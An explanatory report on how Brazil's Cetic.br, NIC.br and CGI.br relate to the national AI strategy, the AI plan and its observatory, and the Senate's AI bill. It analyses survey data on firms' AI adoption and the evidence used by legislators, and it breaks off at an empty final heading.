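# Cetic.br and CGI.br in Brazil's national AI strategy and the debate on its AI bill

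## The three institutions and what their surveys show about AI use

Cetic.br (the Regional Center for Studies on the Development of the Information Society) is a Brazilian research centre that produces national statistics on the use of digital technology. It is a department of the Brazilian Network Information Center (NIC.br), the private non-profit that runs the .br domain. NIC.br carries out the decisions of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, civil society and academia.

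Brazil has made AI policy in three main steps. The science ministry (MCTI) issued a national strategy, EBIA, in April 2021. An investment plan, PBIA, followed, with about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. The Senate then passed a bill for a general AI law, PL 2338/2023, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Cetic.br contributes data to these debates, NIC.br runs an AI observatory, OBIA, and CGI.br votes on political positions, including some on the AI bill. Outsiders easily confuse the three institutions, partly because their names appear together on publications. The latest survey of firms, for example, lists CGI.br as publisher, NIC.br as editor and Cetic.br as the centre that did the work.

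### Who does what, and who pays

CGI.br dates from 1995. Its present structure of 21 seats comes from the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003). Eight seats belong to federal ministries and agencies and one to the forum of state science secretaries. The science ministry picks a tenth member for expertise in internet matters. The other eleven members, a majority, are elected: four from business, four from civil society and three from the scientific and technical community.

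Only organisations vote in these elections. An association must have existed legally for two years to register, and it votes openly. Members serve three years without pay. The current elected members took office under the Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação's *Portaria Interministerial nº 7.829* (2024), which makes 2026 an election year. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a civil society coalition that counts a stronger CGI.br among its main causes, has published a guide to the election, *Eleições CGI 2026* (2026).

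The decree allows CGI.br to set strategic guidelines for the use and development of the internet, promote studies, recommend technical standards and deliberate on questions that others refer to it. It gives the committee no power to legislate or to fine anyone. The committee reads its task of setting guidelines as authority to comment on law. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026* (2026), for instance, cites that task before commenting on new internet rules.

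The same decree allowed a non-profit to take over the domain registry. That non-profit, NIC.br, has carried out the committee's decisions and projects since December 2005. NIC.br and CGI.br are legally separate, but many of the same people run them. According to NIC.br's *Relatório Anual 2025*, three of the seven seats on its board go to government members of CGI.br and four to civil society. CGI.br's coordinator, Renata Mielli, chairs the board, and NIC.br's chief executive, Demi Getschko, sits on CGI.br as its internet expert.

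The money comes largely from people and companies that register .br addresses, for R$40 a year per address. NIC.br's *Relatório de atividades 2024* reports domain revenue of R$101.0 million in 2015 and R$189.8 million in 2024. Domain revenue reached R$193.6 million in 2025, about half of NIC.br's total revenue of R$384.8 million, according to the accounts quoted in BTW Media's *NIC.br and the price of Brazil's internet commons*. CGI.br's own activities cost far less. Its *Resolução 2026/001* (2026) sets aside R$2 million for working groups and commissions and R$6.7 million for members' participation in events.

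Domain fees also pay for the statistics, as Getschko explains in Cetic.br's *Annual Report 2025*. Congress therefore could not end the surveys just by cutting the federal budget, but it could change the governance model they depend on. A bill to do so, PL 4.557/2024, was before Congress in 2025. CGI.br's *Ata Reunião 23/05/2025* (2025) records that the committee's public note on the bill had helped prompt declarations of support from other institutions.

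CGI.br has political opinions and also owns a statistics centre because the decree listed both guidelines and studies among its tasks, and the registry brought in money for both. CGI.br treats this combination as a strength. In the introduction to the latest survey of firms, Mielli calls the committee's work inseparable from the production of data.

One concern is that a body that lobbies on AI law has an interest in which data are collected. Another is that the science ministry chairs CGI.br and is also responsible for the AI strategy and the AI plan. It therefore leads the committee that oversees the people collecting the data, which may help to judge the ministry's own policies.

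Cetic.br's working methods are the best answer to that worry. It has 27 staff and carried out more than 53,000 interviews in 2025. It follows international statistical manuals and consults outside experts from ministries, universities and industry. It publishes its questionnaires and margins of error, and gives access to its microdata. UNESCO has recognised it since 2012 as a Category 2 centre, an affiliated institute that supports other countries, in this case in Latin America and Portuguese-speaking Africa. All this makes its figures hard to distort, but it protects less well against a slanted choice of questions or reading too much into the answers.

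### How Cetic.br counts firms that use AI

TIC Empresas (TIC is Portuguese for ICT) is Cetic.br's survey of firms. The latest edition, *TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), covers active businesses with ten or more workers, except state-owned public companies. Cetic.br takes them from the central business register of IBGE, Brazil's national statistics office. The survey includes manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hospitality, information and communication, and most other services. It excludes farming, mining, utilities, finance, education and health, so it does not count a bank's credit model or a private hospital's diagnostic software.

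Cetic.br groups the firms in the register by region, industry and size, and draws firms at random from each group. Interviewers then telephone and ask for the head of IT or the nearest equivalent, who in some firms is the owner. An interview takes about 25 minutes. For the 2025 edition, they interviewed firms in three waves between February 2025 and January 2026, and asked the AI questions in all three.

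Interviewers approached 49,331 firms and completed 4,174 interviews, a response rate of 8%. In over half of all cases, nobody answered the phone. Cetic.br weights the answers so that the sample matches the register by region, industry and size. This corrects for problems such as the low response in the North, but not for differences among firms of the same region, industry and size. For example, if small shops with someone in charge of IT were more likely than others in the same region both to take the call and to use AI, the estimate would be too high. The published margin of error would not reflect this, because it covers only random sampling error.

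The AI questions date from 2021. Cetic.br adapted them from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and left them unchanged between 2024 and 2025 so that the two years would be comparable. The adoption rate does not rest on a single broad question about "AI". Interviewers go through seven types:

- automation of workflows
- text mining and analysis of written language
- generation of written or spoken language
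- recognition and processing of images
- speech recognition
- machine learning for prediction and data analysis
- machines that move by autonomous decisions, such as robots and drones

One "yes" makes the firm an AI user.

By that test, 13% of firms used AI in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Cetic.br describes the 2025 increase as the first since it began measuring, and puts that year's total at 93,475 firms. Larger firms were much more likely to use AI. Among small firms (10 to 49 workers), the share was 11% in 2023, 10% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. Among large firms (250 or more), it was 41%, 38% and 50%. Among medium-sized firms, it was 32% in 2025. Small firms make up most of the register, so the national rate stays close to theirs.

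Industry matters nearly as much. In 2025 about half of information and communication firms used AI, against a tenth of hotels and restaurants.

Eurostat found that 20% of firms in the EU used AI in 2025, and 42% in Denmark. The comparison with Brazil is fair but no longer exact, because Eurostat added an eighth type of AI that year, the generation of pictures, video and sound. A firm that used AI only to make images would count as an AI user in Portugal but not in Brazil. Cetic.br will add this type in its 2026 edition.

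### What the users do with it

Workflow automation was the most common type of AI in 2025, used by 68% of AI-using firms, but the growth came from text mining, which rose from 22% to 38% of users in a year, and language generation, which rose from 20% to 30%. Cetic.br associates both with generative AI, which includes chatbots. Most users (80%) had bought ready-made software, and 54% had hired outside suppliers to develop or modify a system. In-house development is becoming more common among large firms, where 37% of AI users reported systems developed by their own staff, up from 24% in 2024.

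Table H10 shows what firms use AI for. It covers only firms that already use AI, so reading its figures as shares of all firms would overstate use. The table below combines Cetic.br's *Empresas que utilizaram tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial, por tipo de aplicação* (2026) with the same table from a year earlier (2025). The last column is the 2025 figure multiplied by the 17% adoption rate.

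| Purpose | AI users, 2024 | AI users, 2025 | All firms, 2025 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing or sales | 37% | 44% | 7% |
| Organising administrative processes | 33% | 35% | 6% |
| Business management | 35% | 34% | 6% |
| Digital security | 36% | 34% | 6% |
| Human resources or recruitment | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| Production processes | 24% | 23% | 4% |
| Logistics | 24% | 22% | 4% |

Among firms that use AI, the share using it for recruitment fell by four points. But more firms used AI in 2025, so the share of all firms using it for human resources probably rose slightly, from about 3.6% to about 4.1%. Sampling error could easily account for a change that small. The data do not support the claim that fewer firms use AI to hire.

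### People and other organisations

Cetic.br also measures AI use in education, health and government, and regularly surveys children's internet use. The surveys count different units, such as people or organisations, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the 17% for firms.

Cetic.br's household survey for 2025 found that 32% of internet users had used generative AI. The rate was 59% among users with higher education and 69% in the richest social class. Half of those who used it did so for work. Eurostat's figure for the same year was 32.7%, but that is a share of the whole EU population, not just internet users. About 84% of Brazilians were online in 2024, so the equivalent figure for Brazil would be nearer 27%.

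In 2025, Cetic.br published a qualitative study of AI in schools, based on interviews with experts and focus groups with teachers and students in São Paulo and Recife. Such a study can explain how a class uses a chatbot, but it cannot provide a national rate of use.

### How far to trust the 17%

A yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't distinguish a firm that once tried a text generator from one that runs its warehouse on machine learning. It also doesn't measure spending, how many staff use the tool, or whether any of the firm's work depends on it. Cetic.br concludes that firms use AI mostly in supporting tasks and seldom in their main line of business.

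The answers also depend on the respondent knowing which products contain AI and what colleagues are doing with them. Cetic.br suggests that more respondents said yes in 2025 because of AI's association with generative AI. The rise may therefore combine new use with new awareness, and the survey cannot separate them. Respondents can also report AI use where there is none. Ordinary rule-based software automates workflows too, so workflow automation, the most popular category, probably has the most false positives.

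Figures for individual sectors require even more caution. Cetic.br planned 410 interviews with hotels and restaurants. If a tenth of them use AI, the H10 figures for that sector are based on about 40 firms. A simple calculation then gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for a share near 50%.

The manufacturing figures also look odd, despite a bigger sample. The share of AI-using manufacturers that applied it to production processes fell from 44% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Allowing for the change in adoption, that would mean a drop from about 5% of all manufacturers to under 4%. Because AI use grew that year, noise or a change in how respondents understood the question seems more likely than a real decline on that scale. Cetic.br also warns against drawing conclusions about combinations of its categories, such as small firms in the Northeast, because it did not design the sample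 for them.

### Why IBGE's figure is so much higher

IBGE also measures AI use, through an innovation survey called Pintec Semestral. Cetic.br reports that in this survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024. Cetic.br's own figure for 2024 was 13%. People can therefore make Brazil look advanced or backward by choosing which 2024 figure to quote.

Most of the gap comes from which firms each survey covers. IBGE's figure covers only large industrial companies, and use was highest among those with more than 500 workers. Cetic.br's figure covers firms with ten or more workers, in services as well as industry. Its rate for large firms in 2024 was 38%, close to IBGE's.

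The levels in the two surveys can be reconciled, but the trends fit less well. IBGE's rate more than doubled in two years, while Cetic.br's rate for large firms fell from 41% to 38% between 2023 and 2024 and jumped only in 2025. The surveys cover different industries, firm sizes and years, so the mismatch doesn't show that either series is wrong. But the two series imply different dates for when AI use took off in Brazilian business.

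At the other extreme, *Transformação Digital nos Pequenos Negócios 2025* (2025), from Brazil's small-business support agency Sebrae, found that eight in ten entrepreneurs had used some form of AI. Cetic.br's rate for small firms that year was 15%. Sebrae's survey includes one-person businesses, while Cetic.br's covers only firms with at least ten workers. Sebrae also counts entrepreneurs who had ever used AI, for any purpose.

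## The 2021 strategy, the Brazilian AI Plan and the AI observatory

Cetic.br first asked firms about AI in 2021, after the science ministry had drafted EBIA, so the ministry had no Cetic.br figure on firms' use of AI to base the strategy on. The ministry issued the strategy in April 2021 and a revised text in July. CGI.br and NIC.br became involved afterwards, when the ministry needed organisations to carry out the strategy.

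### How the ministry wrote EBIA

The ministry worked on the strategy in 2019 and 2020. Through a cooperation project with UNESCO, it hired AI consultants to study the technology's likely social and economic effects. It also sent a questionnaire to academics, compared other countries' strategies and held an online public consultation from December 2019 to March 2020. The consultation drew about 1,000 contributions, according to the strategy (MCTI, 2021).

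EBIA has nine themes, which the ministry calls axes. Three apply to all sectors: legislation and ethical use, AI governance, and international aspects. The other six are education, workforce training, research and entrepreneurship, use in business, use in government, and public security. The ministry listed 73 actions under these themes. About a third begin with verbs such as "encourage" and "promote", and only one, introducing AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022, has both a number and a deadline. None has a budget or an organisation in charge. In 2023 the ministry announced a revision to deal with the strategy's deficiencies.

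The text does not mention Cetic.br, NIC.br or CGI.br. For AI use in business, the ministry relied on a press release from IDC, a market research company. IDC reported that 15.3% of medium and large Brazilian firms had AI among their main initiatives and expected that share to double within four years. Cetic.br later asked a wider group of firms a different question, so IDC's figure can't be treated as an earlier point in Cetic.br's series.

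Timing explains why EBIA has no Cetic.br figures on firms' use of AI, but not why it has no Cetic.br figures at all. For example, the ministry cited no data for its claim that Brazilian schools rarely teach or assess digital skills, although Cetic.br already ran a survey of technology in schools. The ministry did use other Brazilian sources. It took its count of 4,429 AI specialists from the federal research council's database of CVs, and an estimate of jobs at risk from Ipea, the government's economic research institute.

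Two of the actions on AI governance mattered later. One was to create a Brazilian AI observatory linked to observatories abroad. The other was to define general indicators and indicators for sectors such as farming, finance and health.

### CGI.br and NIC.br take on the governance axis

A committee to oversee the strategy first met in May 2021, and in July it approved a subcommittee for each axis. Technology industry associations led four of the nine subcommittees. CGI.br and NIC.br jointly led the one on AI governance, and CGI.br also took part in the one on legislation. The details are in the Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a progress report covering events up to December 2021.

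The governance subcommittee was responsible for 15 of the 73 actions. It held one meeting in 2021, a workshop with AI experts in October. It chose the observatory as its priority, and CGI.br became coordinator of that action.

The plan for the observatory, OBIA, gave Cetic.br's TIC surveys a documented role in the strategy by listing them as a source, along with IBGE statistics, government records, databases of researchers and automated searches of websites. OBIA was to start with three tasks: measuring how far organisations and people had adopted AI, storing and sharing material on the subject, and helping Brazil's AI research centres exchange information. Cetic.br was well placed to help with the first, but NIC.br needed new skills for the other two, and the plan included training for its staff.

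Other measurement under EBIA was limited. The progress report's entire diagnosis of AI in Brazil was a count of academic papers, made by CGEE, a strategic studies centre linked to the science ministry. CGEE found 17,800 records from 2013 to 2022 in one database's AI category. However, the same report gives the highest annual count as just over 1,400 papers, which would allow only about 14,000 in ten years. Double counting may explain the difference, since CGEE did not rule out overlaps. CGEE called the data incomplete and presented the count only to demonstrate possible methods.

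The subcommittee on government use had made less progress. Its draft indicators included yearly growth in adoption of "XX%", with the number not yet filled in. EBIA's one measurable target was to have AI in 12 federal services by 2022. Before that deadline, the subcommittee proposed rewording the target so that the government would "encourage" the adoption of AI products and services, with no number or date.

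### The research centres

CGI.br is also linked to EBIA through a network of applied AI research centres, which it co-funds with federal ministries and FAPESP, São Paulo state's research foundation. The centres bring together universities, companies and public bodies to work in fields including health, farming, industry, cities and cybersecurity. One at the University of Campinas, for instance, works on clinical diagnosis and disease surveillance.

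In *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (Senado Federal, 2025), an evaluation of EBIA and PBIA, the Senate's science committee praised the centres as one of the strategy's most tangible results. This gives EBIA a little too much credit, because it gave a place in national policy to a programme that already existed. The committee itself dates the centres from 2020, and the 2021 strategy mentions eight that the ministry was already setting up.

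The committee counted ten centres. OBIA uses a list of eleven, five of them in São Paulo state and none in the North, the Centre-West or the South. The senators wanted more centres in the North and Centre-West. They also objected to the funding model, which depends on calls for proposals and matching money from companies, and asked for multi-year funding tied to results.

CGI.br helps pay for research, but the universities and institutes reach their own findings, so this role does not make CGI.br a source of evidence for the strategy. The centres still matter to OBIA, which can track them and draw on their expertise.

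### From an action in EBIA to a working observatory

By May 2023 OBIA had a pilot website. In a presentation that month, it named four organisations that would build the observatory: NIC.br/Cetic.br, CGEE, the C4AI research centre at the University of São Paulo, and Seade, the São Paulo state statistics foundation. The team was integrating its systems with Cetic.br's to bring relevant indicators into the pilot site. This is the clearest evidence that Cetic.br's data entered an instrument of the national strategy.

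Cetic.br could supply only part of the data OBIA planned to monitor. Its surveys cover the use of AI by firms and people, but OBIA needed other sources for scientific papers, patents, AI skills, the labour market, startups, regulation and technology trends. CGEE already had experience counting papers, and the federal research council's database could show who was working on AI.

NIC.br launched OBIA at a seminar on 4 September 2024, almost three years after the governance subcommittee had made it a priority. The seminar had panels on health, on work and business, and on observatories abroad. NIC.br also released a study of AI in health that day. Luiz Costa's April 2025 slides for CGI.br, *Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (OBIA)*, show a website with four parts: a page about the institution, indicators, a guide to AI research centres, and publications.

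Costa, who works at NIC.br, also described two projects for 2025. One was a hub where the research centres could share knowledge and resources. The other was a repository of documents about AI, in which a language model would extract each document's main points and conclusions and write a summary. That would let a small team cover far more material. But policymakers are supposed to use the site as evidence, and more people could read a mistaken summary than the document itself.

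A second seminar, in August 2025, covered work, education, sustainable development and the effect of AI agents on the web. CGI.br has also cited the observatory in arguing for a seat on the advisory council that the AI bill would create.

### OBIA in the Brazilian AI Plan

The Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA) grew out of the revision of the 2021 strategy (EBIA). President Lula asked for an ambitious AI plan in March 2024, and the government presented one that July. The science ministry (MCTI) had published the final version by mid-June 2025, according to *Final Version* (2025), a notice from LNCC, Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory. That version, MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), is subtitled "AI for the Good of All".

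The plan has five axes: infrastructure and development, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance. Unlike EBIA, it assigns funding to its actions. The total, about R$23 billion, is to come from public budgets, public and private credit, and contributions from companies and partner institutions.

OBIA is action 52, in the plan's fifth axis. The axis has R$103.25 million, less than 0.5% of the plan's total, and R$12 million of the axis's money is for OBIA. The table shows how small this is compared with some other actions.

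| Action in PBIA | Planned investment, 2024–2028 |
|---|---|
| AI for the goals of the federal industrial policy | R$9.1 billion |
| AI for small businesses and sole traders | R$305 million |
| National centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI | R$40 million |
| Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) | R$12 million |
| Brazilian guides to responsible AI | R$0.5 million |

OBIA's small budget does not prove that the government considers it unimportant, because collecting statistics costs much less than building supercomputers. NIC.br does not depend on this money either, since the full R$12 million equals about 3% of its revenue in 2025 alone. The plan assigns OBIA no grants from the main federal science fund, while that fund is to cover the whole cost of the transparency centre.

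It is unclear whether anyone will use OBIA to judge PBIA. NIC.br's *2o Seminário do Observatório Brasileiro de IA* (2025), the concept note for the August seminar, gives OBIA's main purpose as monitoring and evaluating the progress and impact of AI initiatives in Brazil. But the government assigned a separate working group to monitor PBIA. The science ministry coordinates the group, whose other members are ministries, federal funding agencies, the development bank BNDES and the industrial innovation agency Embrapii. MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, a presentation on the plan, lists neither NIC.br nor CGI.br as members. The group can propose changes to PBIA and must report on its execution every year.

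The working group needs to know whether ministries have spent the money and delivered what they promised, while OBIA can show whether more firms or people are using AI. Someone would have to connect the two kinds of information to learn whether the spending made a difference. The working group would be the obvious place to do this, but NIC.br has no seat in it.

Even if Cetic.br had a seat, its existing surveys would fit some parts of the plan better than others. One action in the plan provides R$305 million for small businesses and sole traders, but Cetic.br's survey of firms starts at ten workers, so it would miss all the sole traders and most of the smallest companies. To measure the action's effect, Cetic.br would need to extend the survey or the government would need another source. The survey is better suited to following AI use in larger firms, where it already has comparable figures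 for several years.

A second source of data on AI use within government is the SISP self-assessment, the federal government's own survey of AI adoption. SISP is the system that links the IT departments of federal bodies. Cetic.br has advised on the survey, but the survey belongs to the government and its results are not Cetic.br statistics. A self-assessment can reach many departments cheaply, but the departments have an interest in how the results make them look.

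### The Senate's verdict on both policies

In 2025 the Senate's science committee evaluated EBIA and PBIA together as one national policy. It applied nine criteria from a Senate manual on policy evaluation and drew on official documents and public hearings. The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, was partly judging his own work, because he had signed the July 2021 text of EBIA as science minister. PBIA was the work of the government that replaced the one he had served in.

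The committee found that the policy partly met eight of the nine criteria and fell short on the ninth, risk management and internal control. It saw progress from EBIA to PBIA, which has a more practical diagnosis and roughly sets out how spending should lead to results. But it found that both lacked quantified targets, clear time frames and baseline figures from before the policy began.

Monitoring was a particular weakness. According to Senado Federal, the policy had no formal set of key indicators and no timetable for measuring them. Nobody had decided who would produce the data, check their quality or act on the results. This implies that no statistics, including Cetic.br's, had become official measures of the plan's success.

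The committee is right that PBIA lacks targets for outcomes such as better health care or higher productivity, but its criticism is slightly too broad. The plan gives amounts for individual actions, and LNCC highlights the goal of a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. People can check whether these commitments are met, although Brazil could buy a supercomputer without improving health care or productivity.

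The first of its six recommendations was a national panel of AI indicators with public, up-to-date data, broken down by region, policy area and population group. It suggested the European Commission's AI Watch platform and Stanford University's AI Index as models. It did not mention OBIA, which by then had been online for more than a year and was part of the plan under evaluation. It did not mention Cetic.br or NIC.br either, and CGI.br appears only as a partner in the research centres.

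The omission is weak evidence about the quality of Cetic.br's data, because the committee hardly used statistics. Its list of references has a single entry, the Senate's manual. The senators may not have known about OBIA, or may have wanted something it does not provide, such as a way to track spending and delivery. Part of what they asked for already existed, because Cetic.br's adoption rates for 2023 and 2024, broken down by region, industry and size, are a usable baseline for a plan the government launched in July 2024.

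A baseline alone would not show whether PBIA works. The committee also wanted evaluations that separate the effects of policy from other causes, through methods such as controlled experiments. For example, firms' use of AI rose in 2025, but generative AI was spreading in any case, and researchers cannot tell from a national survey whether a firm adopted AI because of PBIA or because its staff began using a chatbot. Cetic.br's figures could show where adoption is low and whether the gaps are closing. To attribute a change to the plan, researchers would also need to know which firms it had helped and compare them with similar firms it had not.

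The committee received Pontes's report on 8 December 2025, and the Senate later published it in its gazette. The recommendations are suggestions to the president, so the government does not have to create the panel or give OBIA the job.

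## The AI bill and the evidence before Congress

Cetic.br's data had little visible influence on the Senate's version of the AI bill, PL 2338/2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, the member who assesses amendments and proposes a text for the vote. His last two opinions cite neither Cetic.br nor its surveys, and the centre had no speaker at the 14 hearings of the Senate's AI committee. Senators heard mainly foreign examples, legal arguments and the views of the industries and professions the bill would affect.

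### What the Senate passed

The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, with few changes to the text in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* from a week earlier. The bill covers companies and public bodies that develop, distribute or use AI systems. It exempts individuals' private, non-commercial use, systems solely for national defence, and most research and testing before a system reaches the market.

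An organisation's duties under the bill depend on what it uses AI for. The bill bans uses of "excessive risk", such as inducing people to behave in harmful ways, abusive social scoring by the state, and predicting from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. It also bans autonomous weapons, although the exemption for national defence seems to leave the armed forces outside that ban. It bans real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, offenders caught in the act and arrest warrants. The exception for warrants is broad, because cameras used to find wanted people have to scan everyone who passes.

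Twelve other uses count as high risk, including recruitment, student selection, some medical diagnosis, border control and decisions about access to essential services. A system falls outside the category if it doesn't influence the decision or performs only a narrow procedural task.

Under the bill, if a company uses software to filter job applicants, the developer must test the software, keep records of its safeguards and give the employer enough information to interpret the results. The employer must document how it uses the system, look for unlawful discrimination and record how far people supervise it. Whichever of them puts the system into circulation must first assess its impact on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. Regulators could fine a company up to R$50 million per infraction or 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil.

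People affected by any AI system have the right to know that they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and protection from unlawful discrimination. The applicant in this example could also ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. But an explanation need not reveal trade secrets, and a company can replace human supervision with other effective measures if supervision would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

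On copyright, the bill would require AI developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used and to pay the rights holders, who could also refuse to let their works be used. Universities, libraries, museums and similar institutions could mine protected works for non-commercial research without permission. Foreign rights holders living abroad would be paid only if their country gave Brazilians equivalent protection.

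To support innovation, regulators would run "sandboxes", in which organisations test new systems for a limited time under relaxed rules but remain liable for any harm. Small firms, startups and research institutes would have priority. Regulators would also set lighter requirements for small firms and simplified rules for some open-source and public-interest projects.

Some obligations became weaker shortly before the vote. In November 2024 Gomes made it voluntary for most organisations to assess a system's risk level before using it. In December he removed internet platforms' AI systems from the high-risk list, calling the earlier wording too general and citing freedom of expression. The committee then accepted an amendment that left AI for moderating and recommending online content to separate legislation.

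### Who would regulate AI

The bill would create SIA, a national system made up largely of existing regulators. ANPD, the data protection agency, would coordinate it, issue general rules and regulate any industry that has no regulator of its own. Sector regulators would write the specific rules for their fields and decide which AI systems in those fields are high risk. SIA would also include an advisory council (CRIA) and a committee of AI experts. Gomes rejected an amendment giving business confederations three seats in SIA because he saw SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors of society.

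ANPD had asked for a leading role. At a hearing on 19 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), its representative Lucas Borges de Carvalho pointed out that many high-risk uses involve personal data, and added that data protection agencies abroad were already central to AI regulation. Both arguments are reasonable, but ANPD had an interest in the outcome.

A court could strike down the bill's provisions on SIA even if the rest of the law survived. In Brazil, only the president may propose laws that create bodies in the federal executive or give them new functions, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The president's signature would not fix this defect, so the federal government sent Congress a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, to create SIA.

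The companion bill also replaces ANPD with CBIA, a council of ministers, at the top of SIA. PL 2338/2023 requires the coordinating authority to have technical and decision-making autonomy. The president can dismiss ministers at will, so the companion bill would give the government of the day more control over the direction of AI regulation. A ministerial council might find it easier to settle disputes between ministries, but a company or ministry under investigation would have more reason to seek political help.

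### From the jurists' commission to the Chamber

The bill grew out of a commission of jurists that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created in 2022. Pacheco introduced the bill on 3 May 2023. In August the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine it alongside other AI bills, according to Gomes's June 2024 report. The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, postponed a vote planned for July 2024, according to Brasil de Fato. The committee approved the text on 5 December, after senators had submitted nearly 200 amendments. The full Senate approved it on 10 December, with four senators recording their opposition.

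The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, where a special committee took it up with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation whose founder had testified in the Senate. In November it held a seminar in Fortaleza. The Chamber's consultants Carneiro and Fernandes summarised the seminar for members in *Informação Técnica*.

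The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026, saying that the Chamber was still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. An agreement between the two houses matters because any bill the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

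Deputies also took up related questions in other bills. Ribeiro asked colleagues to prioritise incentives for data centres but ruled out adding them to the AI bill, according to Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). The Chamber's science committee approved a consumer rights bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Those provisions overlap with the general AI bill. In late August, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still the AI bill's rapporteur, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

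### Who spoke for NIC.br and CGI.br

The Senate's record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists about 100 appearances by invited speakers. Two were by leaders of institutions connected to Cetic.br. Demi Getschko spoke for NIC.br on 25 October 2023, at a hearing on innovation, competitiveness, education and jobs. Renata Mielli spoke for CGI.br six days later, at a hearing on elections and disinformation.

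Cetic.br surveys firms and schools, so its data was more relevant to Getschko's hearing than to the other. The record shows that both institutions had access to senators, but it lists only the speakers' names and each hearing's topic, so it is unclear whether either speaker cited a survey.

### What the rapporteur cited

Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November 2024 gives his reasons for accepting or rejecting dozens of amendments. It contains no figure on AI use in Brazil, from Cetic.br or anyone else. The table lists some of its main claims about AI and its regulation.

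| Claim or decision | Source Gomes gave |
|---|---|
| Critics find the EU's approach disproportionate and too static | Draghi (2024) |
| Countries such as Brazil need regulation to share in AI's benefits | Declaration by G20 leaders |
| SIA should include a committee of experts | Guidelines from a high-level UN body |
| People supervising AI may trust its results too much | None |
| Remote biometric identification makes errors, mainly against marginalised groups | None |
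| Most AI systems train on large amounts of data | None |

The first source is a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. It supports the claim that the EU's approach has critics. It cannot show what similar rules would cost Brazilian firms. Most duties in the EU's AI Act had also not begun to apply when Draghi wrote.

The last claim led Gomes to drop a criterion from the bill. Under an earlier version, regulators deciding whether a system was high risk would have considered whether an organisation used it on a large scale. Gomes reasoned that because most AI systems train on large amounts of data, this criterion could have imposed heavy regulation on nearly all of them. But the amount of training data is different from the scale of use. A hospital could use a model trained on millions of images for a few dozen patients. Data on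 how widely organisations use AI would have been more relevant to this decision than a general statement about training.

The opinion of 3 December also contains no Brazilian data on AI use. Gomes defended "information integrity" as a criterion for high risk by referring to discussions at the UN, UNESCO and the G20. Both opinions rely on reasoning from his earlier reports, so they do not contain his whole case for the bill.

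### What witnesses contributed

Many witnesses argued from the experience of other countries. Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke at the Senate hearing on 26 October 2023 for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer and trade policy. She said that Canada, South Korea, the United States and the EU had discussed national AI strategies before or alongside regulation, while Brazil's strategy, EBIA, still needed much more substance (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

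Mattiuzzo also objected that the bill gave people the same rights whatever the level of risk. This argument was about the bill's logic and didn't depend on statistics. The version the Senate passed is closer to what she wanted, since it reserves explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk systems, but that doesn't prove her testimony caused the change.

Other witnesses represented groups with a direct interest in the bill. At the July 2024 hearing on risk categories, at least five of the seven speakers came from companies or business associations. Two days later, the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat appeared alongside representatives of Google, banks and startups. Groups representing musicians, journalists and broadcasters had already written to the Senate asking for copyright protection. Such witnesses can explain how a rule would affect their work, but they are poorly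 placed to say how common a practice is nationwide.

### What Cetic.br's data could have added

Senator Izalci Lucas proposed an amendment removing recruitment and the management of workers from the high-risk list. Gomes rejected it, saying that the bill followed international instruments on AI and work without holding back new technology. Neither the amendment's summary nor his reply includes an estimate of how many employers the rule would affect, which survey data might have helped to provide.

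Cetic.br's 2024 survey, published after the Senate vote, implies that just under 4% of firms used AI for human resources or recruitment. Opponents of the amendment could have used this to argue that few firms would face new duties, and supporters could have replied that large firms use AI much more often and receive many applications. The figure would not have settled the question, because the survey doesn't measure how many applicants the software screens or whether it discriminates against them.

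The Chamber could still use such data. Capital Digital (2025) lists the special committee's first hearing request, which was about the bill's impact on competitiveness and innovation. The proposed speakers were from the national industry confederation, the Brazilian AI association, the Central Bank, the OECD and the export agency ApexBrasil, and none were from Cetic.br.

Regulators would need this kind of evidence more often. Before adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, they would have to consult the public and analyse the regulatory impact. Cetic.br's surveys could help them estimate how many firms a change would affect, but only for the uses that its questionnaire covers.

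## What CGI.br has asked Congress to change

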